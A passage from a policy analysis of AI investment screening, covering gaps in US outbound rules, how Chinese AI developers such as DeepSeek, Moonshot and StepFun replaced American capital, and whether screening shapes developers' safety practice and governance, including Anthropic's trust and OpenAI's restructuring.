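In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers to use Nvidia chips they could not get in China. Renting processors gives the customer no ownership of the chips or the building, so investment screening doesn't cover it. Export controls are more relevant, but the Commerce Department's old advice on remote access suggests that they don't cover it either.

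The form of payment can bring a contract back under the outbound rule. If an American cloud company gave a Shanghai start-up $20 million of computing in return for shares, or for a right to buy them later, it would be making an investment. Offering the same computing at a discount probably wouldn't count as one. The US Treasury refused to publish a list of exempt business activities, partly because some might meet the definition of an investment depending on how the parties carried them out.

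The 2026 proposal doesn't close this gap. Sidley reports that the COINS Act also requires the Treasury to define and exempt routine business activities. A broad definition would give cloud contracts firmer protection than they have now.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a Californian developer of large models. The hires included two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. Inflection remained independent, although Microsoft had obtained much of what a buyer would want from it.

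Both companies were American, so investment screening didn't apply. A foreign company could try the same thing. If a Saudi company licensed the models from Larkspur, the fictional Californian developer, and hired its researchers, it wouldn't be buying any shares. CFIUS could intervene only if it treated the staff and technology together as an American business, but Commerce could require an export license for the technology.

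British competition officials have already taken that approach under merger law. In 2024 they decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the license, amounted to a merger, and then cleared it. Britain's investment screening law can also apply to a license alone, as it did with the Manchester vision sensor.

When an American company hires engineers from a Chinese laboratory, whether the outbound rule applies depends on where they work. The rule does not cover license fees or the hiring of engineers who move to Seattle. But it could cover a laboratory that the company opened for them in Shanghai, and the October proposal would ban such a laboratory no matter how small its models were.

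China narrowed this gap more directly in July 2026 by limiting the posting of engineers abroad, but the limits do little to stop engineers who resign and find jobs on their own.

### Investors from countries without such rules

The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, was a cornerstone investor in MiniMax's Hong Kong listing, meaning it agreed before the offering to buy a set amount of shares. American law didn't forbid the purchase, and the United Arab Emirates has no comparable ban on outbound AI investment. The Saudi fund Prosperity7 had likewise been free to back Z.ai before Z.ai listed.

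Part 850 gives other governments a modest reason to adopt similar controls, because the Treasury can exempt some deals involving a country that addresses the same risks itself. Congress has also told the administration to coordinate rules with allies. But the EU has only a recommendation, and a Gulf state that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing has little reason to give up investments in Chinese AI.

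The 2026 proposal would make this route harder for foreign firms that employ Americans, because those employees could no longer direct any investment in a Chinese AI developer. Their non-American colleagues could still make such investments if no American controlled the foreign firm.

### Published models and methods

Skills can also cross borders without a deal. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model to reason. It also released versions of Meta's Llama models that it had trained further on answers from R1. These models combined an American company's models with a Chinese company's methods, and anyone could download them for free.

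Downloading a model is not an investment, so neither inbound nor outbound screening applies. The American export control on model weights covers only unpublished weights, and the proposed outbound rule would not change that. To close this channel, a government would have to restrict publication, which would also affect researchers and companies in its own country.

Published models are most valuable to companies that want to catch up or build products. They give a developer a strong starting point, but not the computing, data and experienced staff it needs to train a better model. Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments, which may be some of the most expensive knowledge a leading laboratory has.

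### Which gaps matter most

The table ranks the gaps for two Chinese companies that can't take private American investment. One is a frontier developer that needs billions of dollars, and the other is a start-up that needs one well-connected backer. Rank 1 is the gap that matters most. The order is a judgment, since nobody publishes totals for the money that passes through each gap.

| Gap | Frontier developer | Start-up | Effect of the 2026 changes |
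| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing contracts | 1 | 4 | Not narrowed |
| Listed shares | 2 | 7 | Exemption kept; sanctions could override it |
| Investors from other countries | 3 | 1 | Harder for firms with American partners |
| Loans and convertible notes | 4 | 6 | Bank lending stays exempt |
| Published models and methods | 5 | 2 | Not narrowed |
| Stakes in funds | 6 | 3 | Exemptions kept, with a later cut-off |
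| Licensing and hiring | 7 | 5 | Narrowed by China for controlled technology |

Access to computing matters most to a Chinese frontier developer because advanced Nvidia chips are harder to replace than American money. Chinese technology companies and state funds can supply much of the missing money. Listed shares are the next most important channel because a single offering can raise billions from thousands of investors. Stakes in foreign funds matter less because each fund spreads its money over many companies.

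A start-up with six employees and no revenue can't raise money on the stock market. Its best substitute for an American venture firm is a foreign one that knows the same customers, potential hires and later investors. A free model can also save it the cost of training its own.

### The case for leaving passive money alone

When a commenter urged the US Treasury in 2024 to close the "passive-index loophole", it replied that its exemptions for listed shares and registered funds "are not loopholes but rather represent a considered decision". The program targets investors who provide advice and contacts as well as money, and an index fund that owns a thousandth of MiniMax provides neither advice nor contacts.

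The rule's strictness toward small private stakes is consistent with that aim. Commenters asked for exemptions for stakes below 5 percent, or for investments of up to $10 million that bought no more than 5 percent. The Treasury refused because a young company may want an investor's approval and contacts as much as the investor's money. Wiseman and Tang reported a $50,000 minimum in the new proposal, but it wouldn't exempt small direct investments in AI. Inside BCI explains that the minimum applies only to deals that investors must report, and direct investments in AI would all be banned.

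This defense is convincing for start-ups. When Benchmark invested in Manus, one of its partners joined the board, and Manus could not have got that sort of help by raising money on a stock exchange. The defense is less convincing for a frontier developer, which already has customers and a reputation and mainly needs money for computing. A billion dollars buys it the same number of processors whether its investors are passive or closely involved.

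The Treasury also applies its distinction unevenly. It limits large stakes in foreign funds partly because a well-known American institution can lend a Chinese company prestige even as a passive investor. But the rule allows the same institution to buy a large block of the company's listed shares, which could also lend the company prestige.

Under a ban on all listed shares, American savers would lose some investments, index funds would have to sell, and foreign investors might buy the shares. The Treasury could instead keep the exemption for trades between shareholders and remove it for new shares and convertible notes, which put cash into the developer.

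## Whether the controls have changed who can build frontier AI

Keeping an investor out of an AI company changes who can build frontier AI only if the company can't get the money elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI can, since they secured about $345 billion in 2026. It is less clear whether Chinese developers can, because Washington restricts American investment in them and Beijing has told some of them to get permission before accepting it.

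### American money before the rules

The most useful baseline is a study by Emily Weinstein and a co-author, summarized in KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*. They searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. American investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 deals, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised.

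The $40 billion is the full value of every deal that an American investor joined, although KrASIA describes it as money from American investors. If a Californian fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. The database doesn't show how much of the total came from Americans, so 37 percent is an upper limit on their share.

Deals with an American participant averaged about $100 million, and the others about $37 million. American investors may have helped companies raise more, or they may have picked companies that could already raise a lot. Most Chinese AI companies had no American investors. Of the deals without an American participant, 92 percent involved only Chinese investors.

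*A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a later count, through 2023. It reports that 243 American investors joined 760 deals worth $40.29 billion in 474 Chinese AI companies. That is 359 more deals than in the count ending in 2021, but only about $90 million more money, or $250,000 per extra deal, which is hardly believable for a period that included large funding rounds. The two counts must have used different definitions or data, so they can't show whether American investment had mostly stopped before the outbound rule.

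The Treasury's notifications don't settle this either, because they include chip deals and leave out many AI investments. The Treasury receives about 57 a year, and it is a coincidence that the 401 deals from 2015 to 2021 averaged the same.

### Other reasons for Americans to leave

American investors had good reasons to leave Chinese technology before any rule required it. In late 2020 the Chinese government began cracking down on its technology companies, which made large profits there look less likely. The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, and by mid-2023 investors could earn about 5 percent on safe deposits, which made start-ups less attractive everywhere. In June 2023 the American venture firm Sequoia Capital announced it would separate from its Chinese arm, now HSG. President Biden signed the outbound investment order two months later, and the rule took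 effect 17 months after that.

Some of the early departures may still have been a response to expected controls. The Congressional Research Service traces Congress's interest in regulating outbound investment to 2016. Lawmakers considered such provisions for the CFIUS reform of 2018 but weakened or dropped them, partly because of pressure from business. A venture fund usually ties up money for about ten years, so by 2021 a cautious manager could reasonably expect a ban before it was time to sell. A study that starts in January 2025 would miss this response, while one that starts in 2021 would count the effects of the crackdown and higher interest rates as effects of the rule.

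Comparing AI with another Chinese industry, such as biotechnology, would help separate the effect of the rule now in force from other causes. The rule doesn't cover biotechnology, but the crackdown on technology companies and higher interest rates probably made investors warier of Chinese start-ups in general. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the share of funding rounds with an American participant fell from 20 to 8 percent in Chinese AI and from 20 to 13 percent in Chinese biotechnology. The seven-point fall in biotechnology would be an estimate of how far AI's share would have fallen without the rule, and the other five points of AI's fall might be the effect of the rule.

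Even those five points might not all be due to the controls. Chinese officials also took a much closer interest in AI than in most industries after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and their instructions to refuse American money would lower the American share too. More importantly, American participation is the wrong outcome to judge the controls by. If the American share falls by five points and Chinese investors fill the gap, Chinese companies have lost some contacts and prestige but no money.

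The 2018 reform of CFIUS is no easier to evaluate. China had begun tightening its own limits on investment abroad in late 2016, and the two countries started a tariff war in 2018, so Chinese investment in American start-ups would probably have fallen without the reform. The reform applied to small stakes in American start-ups that work with critical technologies, so a fair test would compare these companies with otherwise similar American start-ups that don't work with such technologies.

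Better official data may come slowly. The COINS Act requires the Treasury to report to Congress on enforcement and other matters by June 2027 and every year after that. Those reports won't include deals that investors never proposed.

### Who replaced the money

DeepSeek never had American investors, so the controls did not deprive it of any. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until it first raised outside money in 2026. *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (Yang, 2026) attributes the change to rising computing costs and competition for staff. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital put in 3 billion each.

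The terms suggest that DeepSeek had more willing investors than it needed. Most investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages, accept no votes and keep their money in for five years. DeepSeek also checked who was behind the investing funds, to keep out people it didn't want. The national AI industry fund was the only outside investor to buy a direct stake with votes, and it committed 1 billion yuan, or at most 2 percent of the round.

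DeepSeek was close to completing a second funding round of about the same size in late August, at a valuation of about $74 billion before the new money, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). Existing backers including CATL were taking part, and state investors from the city of Hefei were in talks to join.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 from investors including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile. In July it raised another $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, after seeking only $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. By October another private round had valued it at about $50 billion (Kitson, 2026,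 *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*).

StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and nearly $2.5 billion in May, according to ifeng Tech's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). The May investors included the Hong Kong government's investment company and several electronics manufacturers, such as ZTE. StepFun's backers in December 2024 included Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company, according to Zhidx's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

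| Developer | Raised privately in 2026 | Latest reported valuation | Main kinds of backer | Planned listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | $7.4 billion, with about as much again near completion in August | About $81 billion, counting the second round | Founder, technology and industrial companies, some state money | Shanghai, 2027 |
| Moonshot | At least $5.5 billion, plus the round at $50 billion | About $50 billion | Technology companies, venture firms, a state telecoms company | Hong Kong, early 2027 |
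| StepFun | About $3.2 billion | Up to $12 billion, as proposed by investors | Electronics makers, Tencent, state investors | Hong Kong |

The three companies raised about $16 billion in 2026, excluding unfinished fundraising and undisclosed amounts. From 2015 to 2021, Chinese AI deals with at least one American participant totaled less than $6 billion a year on average. Chinese investors have therefore supplied more money to three developers in one year than those deals brought to the whole industry in an average year.

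The money also reaches companies outside this group. The video company Kuaishou arranged a $3 billion funding round for Kling AI, its video-generation business, from technology companies, state investment funds and entertainment firms, according to *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026). Z.ai and MiniMax turned to the Hong Kong stock market. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for much of their AI work with profits from their other businesses, so they hardly appear in start-up funding figures.

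There is less state money in these rounds than the usual picture of Chinese industrial policy suggests. Private companies and the founder supplied most of DeepSeek's first round. But the amounts don't fully show the state's role, because it also influences private investors. Tencent may invest because it expects a profit, because officials would like it to, or both.

Some American money probably also remains. HSG, one of Moonshot's backers, may still be able to call on American commitments made before 2025. The American bank Goldman Sachs is helping Moonshot with its listing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have discussed hosting Kimi K3 and sharing the revenue with Moonshot, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Revenue from American customers would pay for computing just as American investment would, and a commercial hosting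 contract is probably outside the outbound rule.

### How far behind the Chinese developers are

If the controls had deprived Chinese developers of something they needed, the effect should be visible in the performance of their models. The usual measure compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two groups roughly measures the gap between China and the United States.

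*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

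The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the other 29 of the 93 days passed afterward. The measured lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so the choice of measurement date can change it by weeks.

Other measurements give longer lags. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored between two OpenAI models from March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

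Benchmark scores may also understate how far open models trail closed ones in work that customers would pay for. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open models struggled even with those.

The gap has narrowed since the outbound rule took effect in January 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released that month, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Recent models from Z.ai and DeepSeek performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through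 most of 2025.

The narrowing gap suggests that the rule hasn't held Chinese developers back as much as some hoped, but it doesn't prove that the rule had no effect. The gap might have narrowed faster without it. Developers also need time to turn money into data centers and then into models, so a shortage of funds in 2025 might not affect their models until later.

A small effect of lost capital could easily be hidden in these numbers. Suppose a Chinese developer's spending on computing doubles every year. If it permanently loses 18 percent of its budget, about half of the 37 percent in the 2015 to 2021 figures, it reaches each level of spending about three and a half months late. If it loses the full 37 percent, the delay is eight months. The real loss was presumably much smaller because other investors stepped in, and a delay of a few weeks would be impossible to separate from a lag of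 three to seven months that also reflects chips, data and staff.

A model can lag far behind even when its developer has plenty of capital. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Yet Amazon can afford as much computing as almost any company in the world, and no government stops it from buying advanced chips. It may have put fewer people or less computing into Ergo, or chosen a cheaper design on purpose.

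Comparisons of released models also leave out private ones, which Raschka notes may have reached the same scores earlier. If American developers hold back strong models for longer than Chinese developers do, the true gap is wider than any of these estimates.

### Chips or money

Chinese developers' fundraising offers better evidence on whether the shortage of money or of computing capacity matters more. Moonshot sold about a tenth of the company for $3.5 billion in July, more than it had asked for, and was soon seeking money at a price 43 percent higher. A company that badly needs cash usually has to accept a lower price or give investors more rights. Meanwhile, demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity.

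That alone is weak evidence, since American developers also run short of computing power when a model becomes popular. But American companies can order the best chips, which Chinese companies often can't do. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to have. If the accusation is true, Moonshot had the money for chips and took a legal risk to get the ones it wanted. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more money than any start-up, reportedly went to Southeast Asia to rent Nvidia processors.

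DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. In July it told some investors that they would not sign their agreements on schedule, after posts about its founder's alleged comments went viral. *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026) explains that a Chinese executive who admits to lagging behind the United States or relying on Nvidia contradicts the official story of self-reliance, yet access to leading hardware remains a constraint. The money was available again within about a month, but ending the dependence on Nvidia would take much longer.

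The limits on chips and money are linked, however. DeepSeek plans to add about a gigawatt of computing capacity, and a data center that size with leading American chips would cost tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek's two funding rounds together would bring in about $15 billion. It could rent some of the capacity or build in stages, but if advanced chips became freely available, it would probably run short of money. A ban on American investment would therefore matter more if Washington loosened its chip controls, as it has begun to do by approving limited exports of Nvidia's H200.

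Chinese funding could also shrink. StepFun had revenue of nearly 500 million yuan (about $74 million) in 2025 and raised more than 40 times that amount in the first five months of 2026. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about 60 times StepFun's. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the long-term path of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". Chinese investors show no sign of getting tired of waiting for profits, but if they did, StepFun couldn't finance frontier models from its sales, and the loss of foreign investors would become a real handicap.

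In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI secured about 21 times the $16 billion counted above. Moonshot can stay within months of them partly by learning from their results, but it is less clear that a company could take the lead this way. On present evidence, chips limit Chinese developers trying to keep up more than money does, but money could become just as important for one trying to overtake the Americans.

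### Why small entrants may lose the most

Large developers can replace American money with money from Tencent or the stock market. A new company often wants an investor for reasons other than money. Weinstein told KrASIA that Chinese AI companies would find the money with or without Americans, and that the value of an American backer was "more about the name recognition". In the data for 2015 to 2021, 91 percent of the deals with American participants were at the venture stage, which includes a founder's first fundraising.

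Tencent's money is not a perfect substitute for American venture capital. Unlike a venture firm in California, Tencent trains its own models and sells its own AI products, so a start-up that takes its money may be helping a future competitor. State funds are unlikely to offer the contacts abroad that an American venture firm can, and their managers may prefer companies that have already proved themselves, since officials have to justify losses of public money.

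The Treasury's proposed flat ban would shift more of the burden onto small companies. A start-up with a small model would lose its American venture investors, while MiniMax could keep selling new shares to Americans through the stock market.

Chinese policy also complicates raising money from foreign investors. Start-ups that wanted such investors often set up an offshore holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, to control the Chinese business. Moonshot and StepFun both dismantled these structures in 2026 to prepare for their listings, but they could afford the lawyers and had new investors ready. A founder starting today has to decide at the outset whether to accept dollars through an offshore company, knowing that she may have to unwind the arrangement before listing.

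The harm to small companies is easy to exaggerate, because most of them never had an American investor. Americans took no part in 83 percent of the deals in the 2015 to 2021 data. The controls matter to the minority of start-ups that would have attracted American money, though these may well include some of the most promising.

The controls didn't stop DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, which were all founded in 2023, the year of Biden's order, and were all raising billions of dollars within three years. But their founders were unusually well placed. DeepSeek's Liang had a hedge fund, StepFun's Jiang Daxin had been a vice president at Microsoft, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had done his AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. Chinese investors didn't need a Silicon Valley firm to vouch for any of them. An unknown founder from a provincial university might have needed that endorsement, and funding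 databases don't record laboratories that never opened because they couldn't find a first backer.

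## Whether screening changes safety practice and company governance

Chinese developers replaced most of the American money they lost, so screening has probably had little effect on who builds frontier AI. It could still affect how they build it. Safety practice here means four things that an outsider could in principle observe: how thoroughly a developer tests a model before release, how well it protects the weights, whether it will delay a model that does badly in testing, and whether its safety staff can stop a release or only advise against it. Governance means who can appoint directors and who can overrule managers. A change in governance doesn't necessarily change safety practice, because a company can replace half its board and still test its models the same way.

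No published decision by American, Chinese or European reviewers was based on a developer's testing, release policy or alignment work (efforts to make models do what their developers intend). Confidential decisions of this kind may exist, but the legal tests make them unlikely. CFIUS has to decide whether a foreign investment creates a national security risk, and an American developer's careless testing would be just as dangerous if all its shareholders were American. In a 2022 order, President Biden told CFIUS to consider a deal's effect on American technological leadership, including in AI, which gives officials more reason to value speed than caution.

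China's reviewers consider whether an investment affects national security. They gave no reasons in the Manus case. European governments consider security and public order. The EU put its testing requirements for the most capable models in the AI Act, which applies regardless of who owns the developer.

### Four possible routes

Screening could nevertheless affect safety or governance in four ways.

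| Route | How it would work | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions | Reviewers approve an investment only if the developer changes its practice | An agreement with such a term, and a change the developer had not already planned |
| Removing an investor | Reviewers keep out someone who would press for faster releases | Minutes or testimony recording the pressure, and slower releases after the investor left |
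| Scarce money | A developer that loses an investor trains less, or spends less on safety | Its budgets and testing schedules before and after |
| Structure | A company gives investors weak rights so that reviewers will accept them | Drafts or testimony linking the design to a review |

### Conditions and the security of model weights

CFIUS is publicly known to have intervened in two AI investments, one in Rain and one in Cerebras. Both companies design chips, and neither trains frontier models. No mitigation agreement with a frontier developer is public.

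The U.S. Steel deal is the best evidence that CFIUS can change a company's governance. In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the government a single "golden share". The government can use this share to veto plant closures and certain other business decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A similar share in a frontier developer could let officials veto the release of a model. But the administration used its leverage over U.S. Steel to protect jobs and production, and it might want something other than safety from an AI company.

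The aims of reviewers and safety staff overlap most on weight security. A reviewer wants to stop a foreign investor from copying the weights, while a safety team wants to stop anyone from copying them, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Some of the usual terms of a mitigation agreement, such as a separate network for the weights and an independent audit, would help against any thief. Others, such as limits on visits by the investor's employees, help only against that investor. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, most of which don't require owning shares in the company.

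Even if an agreement with a frontier developer became public, its effect would be hard to tell because developers have their own reasons to protect their most valuable asset. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened the security of its model weights under its own safety policy when it released a model that it thought might help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic had then signed an agreement the following month requiring the same measures, the agreement would have added outside enforcement but little new protection.

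The federal government has directly affected the release of a frontier model, but through export controls rather than investment screening. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's license requirement led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. Commerce lifted the restriction after reviewing its national security concerns with the company (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government was worried about the models' safeguards, which is a safety question, and it could act without a foreign investor being involved.

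### Investors who press for speed

There is no public evidence that a foreign investor has pressed an American frontier developer to shorten its testing or release a model early. CFIUS forced the Saudi fund Prosperity7 to sell its stake in Rain, but nothing public suggests that the fund had tried to hurry the company.

Most of the documented financial pressure comes from American investors, and CFIUS has no authority over them. Amazon's milestones for OpenAI and Google's revenue targets for Anthropic reward fast growth, though they don't require either developer to cut its testing.

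Anthropic has reduced its exposure to such investors through private contracts. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 percent, according to Rijo. When Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, the further financing that Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic exchanged conditional financing for money in hand, which probably relieved more of the pressure over revenue than refusing foreign money could have.

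If reviewers removed an investor who wanted faster releases, the developer might not slow down. Its managers may want speed as much as the investor did, and the replacement could want profits sooner. For example, a sovereign wealth fund that plans to hold its shares for decades may be more patient than a venture fund that has to return its investors' money within ten years.

### Amodei's message about Gulf money

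The best evidence on scarcity is a Slack message, obtained by *Wired*, that Dario Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff in July 2025. Anthropic had refused Saudi money the year before. Amodei wrote that the company would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators", as The Decoder quotes him.

He thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without money from investors in the Middle East, who he estimated could supply $100 billion or more (Futurism, *So Much for Ethical AI*). He had previously argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. To reconcile the two positions, he would accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" (American Bazaar), so that Anthropic would keep control of its decisions. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because he thought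 it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over the physical means of producing AI.

Amodei warned that even investors with a purely financial stake could gain soft power from the prospect of more money in later rounds, which might make it harder for Anthropic to refuse their requests. He also worried that the largest investments might require concessions. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making any, and then to hold firm.

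Amodei's message is good evidence that a shortage of capital can lead a safety-minded company to change a policy. Anthropic went from refusing a class of investors to seeking similar ones within about 16 months. The message is weaker evidence about safety practice, because Amodei was discussing who could invest, and the published passages don't show that the company shortened its tests or moved a release date.

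Screening could make a developer more or less independent of its investors. If CFIUS had barred Gulf funds from investing in Anthropic in 2025, the company would have avoided their soft power. But it would have had to ask Amazon, Google or another large backer for more money, and that backer could have demanded more in return. The net effect on Anthropic's independence would have depended on how many other investors were competing to fund it.

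By late 2026, a shortage of money had become a poor explanation for Anthropic's choices. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the private sale alongside it, on top of its existing reserves. Its obligations include $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Even so, losing a $1 billion investment from one fund would not force it to choose between safety research and its next model.

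However, having plenty of money doesn't remove the pressure to move fast. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. On this reading, Anthropic hurries because it fears its competitors, and screening its investors wouldn't change that.

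Outsiders can't answer the question from published accounts, because developers don't report safety spending separately and consistently. Comparing rich American developers with poorer Chinese ones wouldn't answer it either, since the two groups also differ in their laws, customers and publishing habits.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's share structure leaves outside investors, foreign or American, with almost no control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, and the co-founders, through their Class F share, decide most other votes, including the election of the remaining directors.

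Suppose a foreign fund buys 5 percent of the publicly traded Class A shares. Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the vote, so the fund has about 2.5 percent, and the founders could outvote it even if every other public shareholder agreed with it. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The public shareholders would then effectively decide the matter, and the fund would have 5 percent of the vote. The founders would still have a large say, since they each own about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company between them.

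The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

The trustees' control over safety is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company against it. If the company ignored them, they could replace directors, and the board could then overrule or dismiss the managers. The model might be released before that process finished. The threat of dismissal could still make managers more cautious, but there is no public evidence that it has delayed a release.

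The trustees' backgrounds also matter. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz considers this board good for governance but not for AI safety. He also says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. A trustee who can't train a model can still ask whether it passed its tests, but would probably need expert advice to judge whether the tests were any good.

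Investment screening doesn't seem to explain this structure. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, more than two years before MGX invested. It presents the trust as a way to balance profit against the company's public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. American shareholders could press for quick profits as easily as foreign ones, so there was also a domestic reason for the trust. The structure happens to give CFIUS much of what it would want, since an ordinary foreign shareholder can't choose directors or outvote the founders. But it doesn't prevent Anthropic from giving an investor confidential information by contract.

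Cerebras is the one clear case of a company restructuring an investment because of a review, but removing G42's voting rights had no evident connection to the safety of Cerebras's products.

### OpenAI and the state attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 reorganization is a better example of public officials changing how a developer governs itself, and investment reviewers had no known part in it. OpenAI began as a charity, registered in Delaware and based in California, which controlled a for-profit company. The attorneys general of both states must protect charitable assets, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

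OpenAI first proposed that the charity give up control. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it announced that the charity would keep control, and it completed the reorganization in October. The charity holds 26 percent of the stock but can appoint every director (Porcaro 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*).

The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

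These terms affect who can stop a release and how free the company is to delay one, which are two of the four measures of safety practice. They go further than any terms publicly known to have come from an investment review. But the committee isn't publicly known to have halted a model, and the same people fill most of the seats on both the charity's board and the company's, so the committee's independence is largely untested.

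The attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI needed their agreement and could not escape their scrutiny by moving to a more permissive state. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to be sure of all SoftBank's money, so a foreign investor's deadline increased the officials' bargaining power. CFIUS has less bargaining power when it reviews one investor among many, because the developer can turn that investor away.

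The states had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and few other developers did. Their attorneys general could not have demanded the same terms from xAI or Google.

### Special state shares in China

The Chinese government can gain influence inside a technology company by buying a very small stake with special rights. In 2021 an entity backed by the state's internet investment fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A similar entity bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. These stakes are often called golden shares, although they are more like small ordinary investments that come with a board seat.

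The state's director at the ByteDance subsidiary reportedly has a say over business strategy, investment, senior appointments and the content on its platforms. This changes the subsidiary's governance, since an ordinary shareholder with 1 percent doesn't choose a third of the board. The arrangement's known purpose is mainly political control of what people see and read. There is no public evidence that a state director has demanded better tests for dangerous capabilities or delayed a model because of such capabilities.

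The national AI industry fund's voting stake in DeepSeek may be just an ordinary minority holding, since nothing public indicates that the fund can choose a director or veto a release.

Chinese officials can delay a model even if the state owns no shares in its developer. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public. The assessment gives great weight to banned political content but also covers discrimination, privacy and other harms. It applies to companies financed entirely by their founders as well as to those with state shareholders.

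State shares and investment screening are separate tools, but they could reinforce each other. When officials tell a developer not to accept American money without permission, the developer may rely more on a state fund, which may then ask for a board seat. This would show that screening had changed the company's governance. No such case is publicly documented, and DeepSeek had plenty of private investors to choose from.

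### Making safety a condition of approval

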